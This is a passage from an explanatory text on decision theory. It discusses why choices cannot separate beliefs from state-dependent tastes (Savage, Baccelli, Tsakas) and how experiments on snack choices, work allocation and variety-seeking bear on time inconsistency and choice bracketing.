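If utility can depend on the state, we can make sense of the umbrella, the diner who follows the weather and the diner who might wake up ill, but we can no longer work out what people believe from their choices. Someone who would rather bet on sun than on rain may think sun is more likely, or may just have more use for money on a sunny day.

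Consider Mr. Smith again, whose wife faces an operation. Suppose he thinks her chances are even, and that money would be half as enjoyable without her, so that x dollars are worth 2x to him if she lives and x if she dies. An act that pays him a dollars if she lives and b dollars if she dies has an expected utility of

½ × 2a + ½ × b = a + ½b

His neighbour, Mr. Brown, hardly knows Mrs. Smith. He thinks she has a two-in-three chance of living, and x dollars are worth 1.5x to him either way. For him the same act is worth

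⅔ × 1.5a + ⅓ × 1.5b = a + ½b

The two men give every act the same value, so they always make the same choices, and no bet could tell them apart. For example, both prefer getting $30 if she lives to getting $50 if she dies, and both are indifferent between getting $30 if she lives and getting $60 if she dies.

### Rescaling the probabilities

We can do this to anyone's beliefs, because probabilities and utilities enter the expected-utility formula only as products, p(s)u(s, x). Choose any positive factor c(s) for each state and multiply the state's probability by it. The results may not add up to 1, so divide each by their total, C. The new probabilities are

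q(s) = p(s)c(s)/C

To compensate, change the utilities to

v(s, x) = C × u(s, x)/c(s)

The factors cancel, so q(s)v(s, x) = p(s)u(s, x) in every state, and every act keeps its value.

To get from Mr. Smith to Mr. Brown, we multiply the probability of survival by 2 and the probability of death by 1. This turns ½ and ½ into 1 and ½, and dividing by their sum, 1.5, gives ⅔ and ⅓. We then divide each utility by the same factor and multiply it by 1.5, so the utility of x dollars becomes 1.5 × 2x/2 = 1.5x if she lives and 1.5 × x/1 = 1.5x if she dies. If we swapped the factors, survival would have a probability of ⅓, and x dollars would be worth 3x if she lived and 0.75x if she died. A third man with these probabilities and utilities would bet exactly as the other two do.

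Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could describe everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates as having the same beliefs, for example that all states are equally likely. We would then attribute all the differences between their choices to taste.

Mr. Brown's utility doesn't depend on the state, and he satisfies all the postulates. Mr. Smith makes the same choices, so he satisfies them too. Savage's theorem assigns both men probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓, which is right for Mr. Brown and wrong for Mr. Smith. The proof is correct, since only one set of probabilities fits their choices if utility is the same in every state. But their choices can't show whether it is. The postulates exclude a Mr. Smith who would be more cautious or dislike money in one state, but not one who would enjoy every dollar half as much there.

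We can't even tell which events a person considers impossible. Suppose Mr. Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that money would mean nothing to him. He would then see no value in a bet on her death, so Savage's theorem would give her death a probability of 0, even though he thinks it as likely as not. The only safe inference is that someone who cares what they would get if an event happened must think it has some chance of happening.

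Some followers of the philosopher Frank Ramsey start from an event on which the person doesn't mind swapping the two sides of any bet, and assign it a probability of ½. But Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that a probability of ⅓ fits the person's choices just as well, provided that money is worth twice as much to them if the event happens.

Observing more choices of the same kind doesn't separate beliefs from tastes. *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) proves that if people choose somewhat randomly, we can recover only the products of probability and utility, even with unlimited repetitions, unless we measure utility in some other way.

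Baccelli notes that, in any state the person thinks possible, the rescaling doesn't change their ranking of consequences, the relative sizes of the utility gaps between those consequences, or their caution about risk. We can therefore find out almost everything about Mr. Smith's tastes within each state, but not how likely he thinks either state is.

### Savage's reply to Aumann

When Aumann put the case to Savage in his 1971 letter, Savage answered much as he had about the picnic. Mr. Smith wins "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", rather than simply $50. If we describe the consequences this fully, we can reasonably give each a fixed utility.

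Baccelli objects that this again creates impossible acts, such as one that gives Mr. Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even in states where the operation fails. The reply would also let us move any dependence on the state into the consequences. Nobody could then violate P3 or P4, although Savage presented them as real conditions on preferences. Insurance economists often let the value of money depend on a person's health, and they would have to stop describing people that way.

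Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas, 2022, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*).

### Pounds and euros

Choosing whichever description keeps utility the same in every state doesn't settle the matter. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed why in 1990, using an example with two currencies. Baccelli gives a version with two states, which we can tell in pounds and euros.

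A trader knows that a pound will buy €1 if two countries sign a trade deal, but only €0.50 if they don't. She is indifferent between winning £1 if there is a deal and winning £1 if there isn't. The sums are small, so twice as much money is worth twice as much to her.

| | Deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| What £1 buys | €1 | €0.50 |
| What €1 buys | £1 | £2 |
| Probability if a pound has constant utility | 1/2 | 1/2 |
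| Probability if a euro has constant utility | 1/3 | 2/3 |

She is indifferent between winning £1 if there is a deal and winning £1 if there isn't. If a pound is worth the same to her in both states, she must think that a deal has an even chance. But a pound is worth €1 with a deal and only €0.50 without one, so she is also indifferent between €1 if there is a deal and €0.50 if there isn't. If a euro is worth the same to her in both states, she must think that no deal is twice as likely as a deal.

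Each description gives a unit of one currency the same utility in every state, so each looks state-independent to someone who keeps accounts in that currency. They can't both be right about her beliefs, because a prize of £1 in every state is worth more euros in some states than in others. If she lives in London and expects prices there to stay the same, the description in pounds is the better choice. But we would have to learn this from her circumstances rather than her bets.

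### Rankings that include the state

If we could measure how much Mr. Smith values money in each state, we could divide that value out of his bets to find his beliefs. Karni and Schmeidler measure this value by asking people to rank lotteries in which the state is part of the prize, such as "she lives and you have $100". Each lottery comes with its own probabilities, so Mr. Smith can rank them without using his beliefs about the operation.

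We can find his utilities the same way we found the traveller's utility for Bangkok, setting the worst prize at 0 and the best at 1. Suppose he gives these answers.

| Prize | Utility |
|---|---|
| She dies and he has nothing | 0 |
| She dies and he has $100 | 0.1 |
| She lives and he has nothing | 0.8 |
| She lives and he has $100 | 1 |

An extra $100 is worth 0.2 to him if she lives and 0.1 if she dies. In his real bets, he values a dollar paid on her survival twice as much as a dollar paid on her death. His tastes fully explain this, so he must think the two events equally likely. Mr. Brown makes the same bets, but he would value an extra $100 equally in both states, so he must think survival twice as likely as death.

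The method requires Mr. Smith to rank prizes within each state the same way in these lotteries as in his real bets. Tsakas writes that Schervish and his coauthors also let people compare lotteries in different states, and that Karni has proposed other methods that use preferences conditional on different events.

All these rankings go beyond anything Mr. Smith could choose. To choose "she lives and you have nothing" over "she dies and you have $100", he would have to choose the result of the operation along with the money. Baccelli contrasts these rankings with Savage's reply, which needs impossible options, whereas here every lottery makes sense by itself but choosing between two of them may be impossible. An economist who accepts only choices as evidence therefore can't use Mr. Smith's answers. Baccelli argues that a complete solution for expected-utility maximizers who can't affect the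 state requires answers like his.

The method also can't always recover beliefs. If Mr. Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that money would then mean nothing to him, his answers would show this. We would then know that his lack of interest in betting on her death doesn't mean he expects her to live, but we still wouldn't know how likely he thinks she is to die.

### An archer who can miss on purpose

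The economist Jacques Drèze showed in 1961 that choices can be enough to tell beliefs apart from state-dependent tastes if the person can influence which state occurs. In his example, an archer who is offered $100 for missing the target may miss on purpose. This influence gives us more information because he doesn't use the same probabilities to evaluate every bet, even though it seems to make his bets an even worse guide to his beliefs.

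Suppose a person can set his chance of hitting a target anywhere between ¼ and ¾ without extra effort, and that a dollar is always worth 1 to him. A promise of $100 for a hit is worth 75 to him because he will try to hit, and a promise of $100 for a miss is also worth 75 because he will try to miss. The two bets are worth 150 in total, while a certain $100 is worth 100. If he had no influence over the outcome, the values of the two bets would add up to 100, so we can tell from his choices that he has some influence.

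Now try to rescale his beliefs, with a factor of h for hits and m for misses. The new probabilities have to add up to 1 both when he tries to hit and when he tries to miss:

¾h + ¼m = 1

¼h + ¾m = 1

The only solution is h = m = 1, which changes nothing. For Mr. Smith we had only one equation, ½h + ½m = 1, where h is the factor for survival and m the factor for death. It has infinitely many solutions, including h = 4/3 and m = 2/3, which turn his probabilities into Mr. Brown's.

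In general, Baccelli proves that no rescaling is possible if the person uses as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. Sets are independent if none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. The result also assumes that influencing the state takes no effort, or takes the same effort however the person does it. In practice, it often takes effort, and the amount may depend on what the person is trying to achieve.

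Drèze's method doesn't help with Mr. Smith, because he can't affect the operation. It also doesn't help with a state that has already occurred, because no one can influence it. Drèze himself wrote, almost as a paradox, that we can define a subjective probability precisely only when the person chooses it.

### Caution in place of influence

According to Baccelli, decision theorists commonly believed that the problem is equally serious for every model of belief, and that we can use choices to solve it only when people influence the state. Baccelli's 2017 paper reflected the first view, but Baccelli rejects both in the 2019 paper.

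The argument uses models in which people don't maximize ordinary expected utility. In one of them, maxmin expected utility, a person considers a range of probabilities and values each act at its lowest expected utility across that range. Suppose a cautious gambler thinks the chance of rain is between ¼ and ¾, and a dollar is always worth 1 to her. She values a bet that pays $100 if it rains at 25, because she assumes the chance of rain is ¼. She also values a bet that pays $100 if it stays dry at 25, because she then assumes the chance of rain is ¾. She values a certain $100 at 100.

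The gambler uses the same two sets of probabilities as the archer, so we get the same two equations and the same single solution. The archer gets the best probability for each bet because he can bring it about, while the gambler fears the worst one. We can therefore recover her range of probabilities even though she can't influence the weather.

Baccelli concludes that the problem is harder for expected utility than for many of its rivals. This is awkward for orthodox decision theory, because the people whose beliefs we can't recover are the ones its proponents usually consider ideally rational.

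Baccelli sets out the limits of this solution. With three states, the gambler would need three independent sets of probabilities, which she may not have. Without them, we could rule out some alternative beliefs but not all. We also have to assume that her utility depends on the state in the same way for every act, or we could rescale each act separately. This assumption is weaker than Savage's, but we can't test it by observing her choices either.

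However, the range from ¼ to ¾ may reflect more than her beliefs. Someone with a narrower range in mind might bet the same way because they dislike uncertainty. We would then have separated her beliefs from her taste for money, but not from her attitude to uncertainty.

### Learning from a clinical trial

Tsakas's remedy uses ordinary bets on an additional question. In the main example, a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness. His wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth much more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together.

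An insurer offers to pay her $100,000 if he is still paralysed after a year, and she would pay at most $10,000 for the policy. If we assumed that a dollar was worth the same to her whether or not he recovered, we would conclude that she thought his chance of recovery was 90%. In fact, she thinks it is 10%, and a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. With the policy, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't, and these balance because 0.1 × 81 × $10,000 = 0.9 × $90,000.

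Now suppose the husband is in a clinical trial, with an even chance of getting a promising drug or a placebo. His wife knows the odds but not which he got. We offer her bets on whether he got the placebo, some that count only if he recovers and others that count only if he stays paralysed. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. So within each set of bets, a dollar is worth the same to her whichever treatment he got, and we can infer her beliefs from her bets in the usual way.

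Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance of the placebo at 12.5% if he recovered and 75% if he didn't. The overall chance of the placebo is 50%, so her probability r that he will recover, given the trial, must satisfy

0.125r + 0.75(1 − r) = 0.5

This gives r = 0.4, from which we can fill in the rest.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

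The placebo doesn't affect his chances, so her original belief is her probability of recovery given the placebo, which is 0.05/0.5, or 10%.

We need only two new probabilities from her bets, along with the even chance of a placebo. She has to accept that the chance is even, and she has to revise her beliefs by the rules of probability, although Tsakas suggests how to correct for people who don't revise them that way. The drug must have no side effects that matter to her, and her husband must not know about the trial, because a placebo might make him feel better if he did.

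If there is no trial, Tsakas suggests telling her that a doctor has predicted recovery but has an even chance of being a charlatan. We would then ask her to bet on whether the doctor is a charlatan, again separately for each state of her husband's health.

We can't use ordinary choices to test whether she is indifferent between the drug and the placebo once she knows how her husband is, so Tsakas's assumption is no more testable than Savage's. But Savage assumes that utility doesn't depend on the state, whatever the states are, while Tsakas can look for a side question that suits the case. *Belief identification by proxy* compares this flexibility to the choice of an instrumental variable, which economists use to isolate one influence from others they can't measure.

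Sometimes researchers only need to know whether a stated belief is too high or too low. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) gives a test that takes one extra question. A Democrat reports how likely her party's candidate is to win an election, under a scheme that rewards accuracy with a better chance of a prize. She then chooses between two coin tosses. In the first, either she gets the prize and the researchers donate to the campaign, or neither happens. In the second, exactly one of these happens.

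The donation makes a victory more likely. If she chooses the first toss, the prize must be worth more to her when her candidate wins, so she had a reason to overstate the chance of victory. If she chooses the second, she understated that chance. If she is indifferent, she reported it truthfully.

### Probability as a convention

Some theorists consider these remedies unnecessary. On their view, a utility function that is the same in every state is a convenient convention, and the probabilities that go with it don't have to match anything in the person's mind. The convention predicts Mr. Smith's choices between bets as well as any other description does.

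It is much less useful to anyone who wants his opinion. In Baccelli's version of the story, Mr. Smith is a surgeon, and his wife may want to know what he thinks of her chances before she agrees to the operation. The convention would give her ⅔, based on his bets, when he believes the chance is ½. In another of Tsakas's examples, the paralysed man's employer will extend the man's contract only if the chance of recovery is above 80%, and wants to rely on the wife's judgment. The convention gives 90%, so the employer would extend the contract, although she thinks the chance is 10%.

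We also couldn't tell whether people disagree. If Democrats and Republicans bet differently on an election, they may disagree about who will win, or money may be worth more to each group when its own side wins. Researchers who study wishful thinking need to know which, and so does anyone who worries that voters no longer agree on the facts. Many results in economics also assume that people start from the same beliefs. Under the convention, that assumption would only be about the probabilities we chose to describe people with, so it could hold even if they really disagreed.

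The convention can misrepresent tastes as well. Under it, we would say that the paralysed man's wife values money equally whether he recovers or not. And if our diner paid more for a curry voucher valid only on cold days than for a salad voucher valid only on hot ones, we might conclude that she expected cold weather, when she actually likes curry in the cold more than salad in the heat.

We could ask her what weather she expects. Robert Nau has argued that true probability makes sense only if we take it as basic and learn about it from what people tell us. Economists have generally preferred bets because they want to know the beliefs people are prepared to act on, which may differ from the ones they state.

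## Can choices show whether a reversal is inconsistency or a change of taste?

Choices made at different times raise a similar difficulty. Suppose that on Monday the diner orders a salad for the following Monday, but when that evening comes she asks for curry. She may have eaten salad on Sunday, or the weather may have turned cold, and in either case one fixed utility function can explain both choices. But she may instead be someone who always plans to eat salad and always gives in to curry. Economists call such a person time-inconsistent, because what she wants for a given evening depends on whether she chooses in advance or on the spot, even if she learns nothing in between.

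The usual test is the direction of the changes. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of someone who has just had a salad and might want a burger today and a salad next week. Changes of taste like this should be random, so if most people's choices change in the same direction, a change of taste seems a poor explanation. In another example from the slides, 60% of thirsty people chose some juice now over twice as much in five minutes, but only 30% chose juice in 20 minutes over twice as much in 25.

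That comparison is between a short delay and a long one, and nobody has revised a plan. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) documents both this kind of reversal and actual revisions of plans. The experiments relevant to the diner who changes her order are those in which people choose in advance and can then choose again.

### Snacks in Amsterdam

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each employee chose a healthy snack (an apple or a banana) or an unhealthy one (a chocolate bar, crisps or nuts) to receive a week later. The researchers told them whether the snack would arrive just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. A week later they came back at the promised time and let everyone choose again.

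| Appetite when choosing in advance | Appetite when the snack arrived | Chose healthy in advance (out of 50) | Share of these who switched to unhealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 11 | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 23 | 82% |
| Hungry | Full | 28 | 69% |
| Full | Full | 37 | 62% |

Overall, about 50% chose a healthy snack in advance, but fewer than 20% took one on the day. Only about 5% of those who first chose an unhealthy snack switched to a healthy one.

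People chose more unhealthy snacks for a time when they expected to be hungry. They also did so when they were hungry while choosing, even if they would be full when the snack came. But Read and van Leeuwen argue that people's failure to foresee their appetite doesn't explain why they switched. Those in the last row had just eaten lunch on both occasions, so they could predict what they would want by asking themselves what they wanted now. Most of those who had planned to eat fruit still changed their minds.

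Read and van Leeuwen explain the reversal by the extra weight people give to immediate benefits. Suppose a healthy snack brings a benefit of 25 when eaten and 200 later, an unhealthy one brings 100 at each time, and delayed benefits count half as much as immediate ones. On the day, the healthy snack is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150. A week earlier, all the benefits are delayed, so the healthy snack is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100. Economists call this extra weight on immediate benefits present focus, and write the weight on delayed benefits, here ½, as β. A person with a β of 1 has no present focus.

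### A consistent explanation

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with no present focus could produce the same results. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will feel gorged when the snack arrives and crave something light. The unhealthy snack is then worth 5 less to them than the healthy one. Otherwise it is worth 1 more. If they have to choose in advance, the expected advantage of the unhealthy snack is

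0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2

so they should choose the fruit. When the day comes, there is an 80% chance that they don't feel gorged, and then they should switch. They never disagree with their earlier selves. They have only learned something about their appetite.

This is a state-dependent utility function like that of the diner who might wake up with a stomach bug. To match the experiment, Strack and Taubinsky suppose that 38% of people can't tell in advance whether they will feel gorged and 62% can. All of the first group choose fruit in advance, as do the 20% of the second group who know they will be gorged, which makes about 50% altogether. On the day, only the 20% who are actually gorged want it. About 30% of people switch from healthy to unhealthy and nobody switches the other way. (Strack and Taubinsky put the first figure at 38%, but a fifth of those people turn out to be gorged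 and keep their fruit.)

This explanation of what happened in Amsterdam is hard to believe. Most of these people would have to know a week ahead whether they were going to overeat, and those who didn't would have to dread a chocolate bar on a full stomach five times as much as they would otherwise enjoy it. But their choices can't rule it out. We know which snack each person took, but not how strongly they preferred it, so we can assume the rare craving for fruit is as strong as the explanation requires.

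### When choices do rule out consistency

To examine whether better data would solve the problem, Strack and Taubinsky imagine an observer who has far more data than any real experiment provides. The observer knows how a person ranks the options in advance, every ranking the person might have later, and exactly how often each later ranking occurs. A consistent person has a state-dependent utility function and ranks the options by it once they know the state. When choosing in advance, they rank the options by its expected value, using the correct probabilities.

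The main results concern options that lie along a line, such as the number of curries to order for next week. A ranking of these options is single-peaked if the person has a favourite number and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. With only two options, such as a healthy and an unhealthy snack, every ranking is single-peaked.

A simple dominance violation occurs when a person prefers x to y in advance but prefers y to x later, whatever the state turns out to be. Indifference at one of the two times also counts, as long as there is a strict preference somewhere. According to Theorem 1, if the later rankings are single-peaked without ties and the observer knows the whole advance ranking, a consistent person could have produced the data if and only if there is no simple dominance violation.

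If the observer knows only part of the advance ranking, there must also be no cyclic dominance violation. Suppose that when the diner plans her week, she prefers four curries to two and one curry to three, but when the week comes, she always prefers two to one and three to four. She never compares the same pair at both times, so no preference can reverse. But a consistent utility function would have to rank four above two, two above one, one above three and three above four, which is a cycle.

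Theorem 2 covers strictly concave utility functions, where each further curry adds less utility than the one before, or takes away more. A consistent person with such a function could have produced the data if and only if the rankings are single-peaked at both times and there is no simple dominance violation.

Neither theorem involves the probabilities. If someone plans to eat fruit and then wants chocolate 99 times out of 100, we can suppose that chocolate is usually better by 1 and that fruit is better by 100 on the remaining occasion. Chocolate's expected advantage is then 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the plan was right. We could rule out consistency only if the person wanted chocolate every time. Strack and Taubinsky knew of no experiment of this type whose data showed that pattern. The final version of their paper, published in 2026, keeps this conclusion.

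Options that don't lie along a line allow one more kind of contradiction. Suppose the diner ranks six dishes in advance and then again on the evening, which may be warm or cold.

| Place | In advance | Warm evening | Cold evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **curry** | pasta | soup |
| 2 | pasta | **salad** | **curry** |
| 3 | **salad** | stew | pasta |
| 4 | soup | **curry** | **risotto** |
| 5 | **risotto** | soup | stew |
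| 6 | stew | **risotto** | **salad** |

No pair of dishes reverses on both kinds of evening. But in advance, curry, salad and risotto rank first, third and fifth, so their utilities must add up to more than those of the other three. On both warm and cold evenings, they rank second, fourth and sixth, so their utilities must add up to less. No average of the two evenings can therefore match the advance ranking. Strack and Taubinsky prove that, in general, choices can rule out consistency only if one lottery is clearly better in advance and another is clearly better in every state, as here. This conflict can't arise if every option is sometimes the person's favourite, as many standard statistical models of choice assume.

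In practice, researchers usually observe each person choosing once in advance and once later, so they have to treat people who made the same plan as if they were alike. Most of the results hold without this assumption, and having less data only makes inconsistency harder to detect.

### From 0.15 to 8.17

Many experiments try to measure how strong present focus is, often by asking people to divide work between two dates. Strack and Taubinsky imagine someone who has to split one unit of work between two sessions. In advance, the person plans to do half in each. When the first session arrives and they can change the plan, they do 45% of the work in that session on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. These averages are close to those in a 2015 experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger.

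The person seems to be putting work off. We can estimate how strongly by assuming that the disutility of doing an amount x is x^γ times a number for how hard that session is, and that on the day of the first session the person multiplies the disutility of the second by β. The estimate of β depends on what the person has learned since making the plan.

| What the person learns before revising | k | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
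|---|---|---|---|
| How hard each session is, independently | 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only how hard the second session is | 1 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only how hard the first session is | −1 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard the first is, with a more than proportional effect on the second | 5 | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How hard the first is, with a less than proportional effect on the second | −3 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Every row fits the same choices exactly. A β of 0.15 means the person hardly cares about work they can put off, while a β of 8.17 means they mind it about eight times as much as work they have to do now.

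We can reproduce the table from the derivations in Strack and Taubinsky's supplement, which all have the form

log β = (γ − 1)m + k(γ − 1)²v/2

Here m and v are the average and variance of log(x/(1 − x)), about −0.2 and 0.25 in this example, and k comes from the assumption about learning. In the first row, k is 0 and log β is −0.2 when γ is 2, so β is 0.82. In the last two rows, making the first session 1% more difficult makes the second 1.5% or 0.5% more difficult. The estimate of β grows without limit as the increase for the second session approaches 1% from above, and falls towards zero as it approaches 1% from below.

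The reason is much the same as with the gorged snackers. Strack and Taubinsky assume that a session is usually a little easier than average and occasionally much harder. Someone who learns only about the first session will usually find it easier than expected, so a consistent person would usually do more than half the work in it. If they do only 45%, they must have a strong present focus. Someone who learns only about the second session will usually find it the easier one, which gives them a good reason to put work off, so a weaker present focus can explain the same 45%.

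According to Strack and Taubinsky, the standard method for analysing such experiments amounts to assuming the first row. That assumption may be right in a particular case, but the choices don't support it over the other rows, and the method doesn't even give an upper or lower limit for β.

### Putting a price on the change

Since the difficulty comes from not knowing how much people prefer one option to another, Strack and Taubinsky suggest asking them to price the difference. Suppose that, a week in advance, someone would give up $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is an 80% chance that they would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack and a 20% chance that they would give up $5 for the healthy one. The healthy snack is then worth an average of

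0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20

more than the unhealthy one. A consistent person would have offered 20 cents for it in advance, so this person is inconsistent, although they make the same choices between snacks as the consistent person who might feel gorged.

This test works only if the value of the money doesn't depend on which snack the person gets or on whatever changes their appetite. We also have to know how the value of money rises with the amount, though for small sums we can usually assume that two dollars are worth twice as much as one. Both decisions should involve money the person will receive on the same later date. If that date is far enough away, nothing they learn during the week is likely to change how much they expect the money to be worth.

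The test needs something whose value stays the same when the person's tastes change, as did the attempts to separate beliefs from tastes. In the example of the two work sessions, we could use the second session instead of money if we put it a year away, since people are unlikely to learn much this week about how busy they will be then.

A 2019 experiment by Augenblick and Rabin plausibly meets the conditions. They asked people how much work they would do for various payments. The payments would come later whether people decided in advance or on the day of the work. Someone with a β of 0.8 would on average want 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much pay for the same work when deciding on the day as when deciding in advance.

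Without something of constant value, β could lie anywhere between the lowest and highest estimates for individual people. For the 2015 experiment on dividing work, Strack and Taubinsky find a range of 0.66 to 1.12, even after excluding the most extreme 20% of estimates.

A researcher could avoid all this by assuming that nobody's tastes change by chance between the two choices. If so, people who revise their plans once should revise them similarly the next time. But Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger twice measured people's tendency to switch to less healthy food, and the correlation between the two measurements was only 0.2 to 0.33. Strack and Taubinsky conclude that stable differences between people explain 4% to 11% of the variation in switching. Careless answers could explain some of the rest, but chance changes of taste probably explain much of it.

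Another common test is to offer people a way to commit to their plan. Someone who pays to prevent a later change of mind seems to expect a change they would disapprove of. In the 2015 experiment, people who wanted to commit also tended to have lower estimates of β, which is some evidence that those estimates reflect real differences between people. But an inconsistent person might refuse the offer because they want to stay flexible or don't foresee the problem, and others might accept it by mistake. Strack and Taubinsky find that adding this information still isn't enough to determine β.

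Strack and Taubinsky also think the existing experiments have some value. In most published papers, people switch towards the more immediately gratifying option, and they doubt that this is a coincidence. Present focus is still the most likely explanation of the Amsterdam results, but we believe this partly because of what we already know about how people respond to chocolate.

### Asking for a plan

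An observer could learn more by asking for a plan that covers every state. On Monday, the diner could write down what she wants next Monday if the evening is cold, if it is hot, and if she had salad the night before. If she then follows the plan, her change of order was part of it. If she wrote that she wanted salad on cold evenings but asks for curry on one, she is inconsistent.

Strack and Taubinsky note that a theorist who could observe such plans, along with how hungry the person was, what they last ate and how warm the day was, would have much richer data than experiments on reversals usually collect. With such data, consistency is a far more demanding requirement. These plans are acts in Savage's sense, but last night's dinner counts as part of the state only if the person had no control over it.

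*When Fair Isn't Fair* uses such plans to study reversals about fairness. Before a chance event, people most often chose the option that was fair given what they knew then. Once they knew the result, they switched to the option that was fair given that result. To check whether this was inconsistency, the experimenters also asked what people would choose after each possible result and whether they wanted to commit themselves in advance. They concluded that the most common attitude was a consistent preference for applying a simple fairness rule each time.

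An observer who sees only what people end up doing can infer less. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) finds it very hard to work out what inconsistency implies for a single sequence of choices. This becomes manageable with several sequences and fewer assumptions about the form of the person's preferences.

### Three snacks at once

Reversals also occur in choices about variety, where a bored diner's reversal would seem easier to defend. Itamar Simonson's 1990 paper *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* reports an experiment in which people chose three snacks, one for each of three days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with only 9% of those who chose one each day.

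Simonson and Winer (1992), in *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference*, found a similar pattern in supermarket records. The more yogurt people bought on one trip, the more likely they were to include flavours they didn't usually buy.

If boredom explained the variety in the advance choices, people choosing day by day should have wanted just as much variety. In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) tried to find out why people want less when they choose day by day. They offered six snacks, including chocolate bars, tortilla chips and peanuts, to 378 students in 16 university classes that met once a week. Each student received one snack a week for three weeks.

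| How students chose | Three different snacks | Average number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| One each week | 8% | 1.61 |
| One each week, with a reminder of earlier choices | 16% | 1.66 |
| All three in advance | 45% | 2.27 |
| All three in advance, after tasting every snack | 46% | 2.29 |
| All three in advance, with a taste of every snack to follow | 34% | 2.14 |

The extra groups test some sensible reasons for choosing variety. Students who were unsure what they liked might choose different snacks to avoid getting three bad ones or to find out which was best. A taste of every snack should have weakened both motives, but it made no significant difference. Students who chose week by week might have wanted variety but forgotten what they had eaten. Reminding them also had no significant effect.

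A student who tastes a chocolate bar today still doesn't know whether they will feel like chocolate in two weeks, so the experiment doesn't remove all uncertainty about taste. But if moods changed, the students who chose week by week should normally have picked more variety, since they could follow each new mood.

Read and Loewenstein also asked the students who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer a different snack. Of the 84 with complete answers, 37 changed their minds at least once, and 31 of these wanted less variety. The students couldn't exchange the snack, so they had little reason to admit to a mistake.

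Strack and Taubinsky's snackers suggest a way to defend the original plans. Suppose repeating a favourite snack is usually worth 1 more than switching, but there is a 20% chance that a student will be so tired of it that repeating is worth 5 less. The student should then plan to switch, and will usually regret it. Choices alone can't rule this out, but ratings of enjoyment can, because they measure how much people like each snack, as prices do.

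### Forecasts of boredom

Kahneman and Snell collected such ratings in a 1992 experiment that Read and Loewenstein describe. People ate a bowl of yogurt while listening to the same piece of music on seven days in a row. On the first day, they predicted they would like both much less by the seventh. But they liked the yogurt more at the end than at the start, and their liking for the music fell less than they had expected. If people were occasionally becoming very tired of the yogurt, their average rating should have fallen.

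Read and Loewenstein think people underestimate how much a gap between helpings matters. A second chocolate bar is unappealing right after the first, and people expect to feel much the same a week later. If so, students who choose two of one snack and one of another should put the single one in the middle to keep the repeats apart. About 65% of those who chose in advance did this, compared with 28% of those who chose week by week.

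In a further experiment, 122 graduate students made imaginary snack choices for three consecutive days and for three consecutive weeks. Those who began with weeks averaged 2.17 kinds for the weeks and 2.22 for the days, as if the length of the gap made no difference. Those who began with days averaged 2.32 kinds for the days but only 1.90 for the weeks, perhaps because the comparison drew their attention to the longer gap. In a version with real snacks and 61 students, those who had first imagined daily snacks averaged 2.00 kinds for the weeks and those who hadn't averaged 2.29, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

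A mistaken forecast isn't a change of taste. The student's utility function over histories can stay the same throughout, ranking a favourite snack every week highest, while the student holds a false belief about how good those weeks will be. The shopper who bought too much of a food that became less enjoyable made the same kind of mistake in the opposite direction. Strack and Taubinsky's definition of consistency requires correct expectations, so they would count the student as inconsistent, along with those who give in to temptation.

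### Two houses on Halloween

People also seem to want variety when they see several choices as a set. On Halloween in 1993, Read and Loewenstein offered 38 children two similar kinds of chocolate bar, Milky Way and Three Musketeers, at two neighbouring houses. All 13 children who could take two bars at one house took one of each. Of the 25 who took one bar at each house, only 12 got one of each, although the houses were less than a minute apart and nobody ate anything in between.

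Neither boredom nor a forecast of boredom can easily explain this, because both groups were collecting two bars to eat later. Read and Loewenstein call it choice bracketing, and point out that it could lead to a money pump. Suppose someone prefers an orange to a chocolate bar, but prefers one of each to two oranges, and now has one of each. If a trader gets them to think about the chocolate bar by itself, they will pay a little to swap it for an orange. If the trader then gets them to think about both items together, they will pay to swap back. The bored diner was safe from this because she valued whole histories, so she would have noticed that she already had an orange. Read and Loewenstein add that people are protected because they usually remember their earlier choices and are reluctant to part with what they have.

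Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, tested whether people take the connections between their choices into account. Their experiments covered risky investments, dividing money between people, and shopping. They found that treating each choice separately best described 74% of people, while considering all the choices together best described 13%. In the shopping task, differences in taste can't explain why people treated choices separately, because the experimenters set the value of each combination of goods.

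People's choices also depend on how a seller presents the items. In four experiments, *The Offer Framing Effect* finds that people choose more variety when they pick two individual chocolate bars than when they pick a ready-made pair. A utility function over histories gives the same two bars the same value either way, so it can't represent this difference unless the outcome includes the form of the offer.

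### Choosing a song you like less

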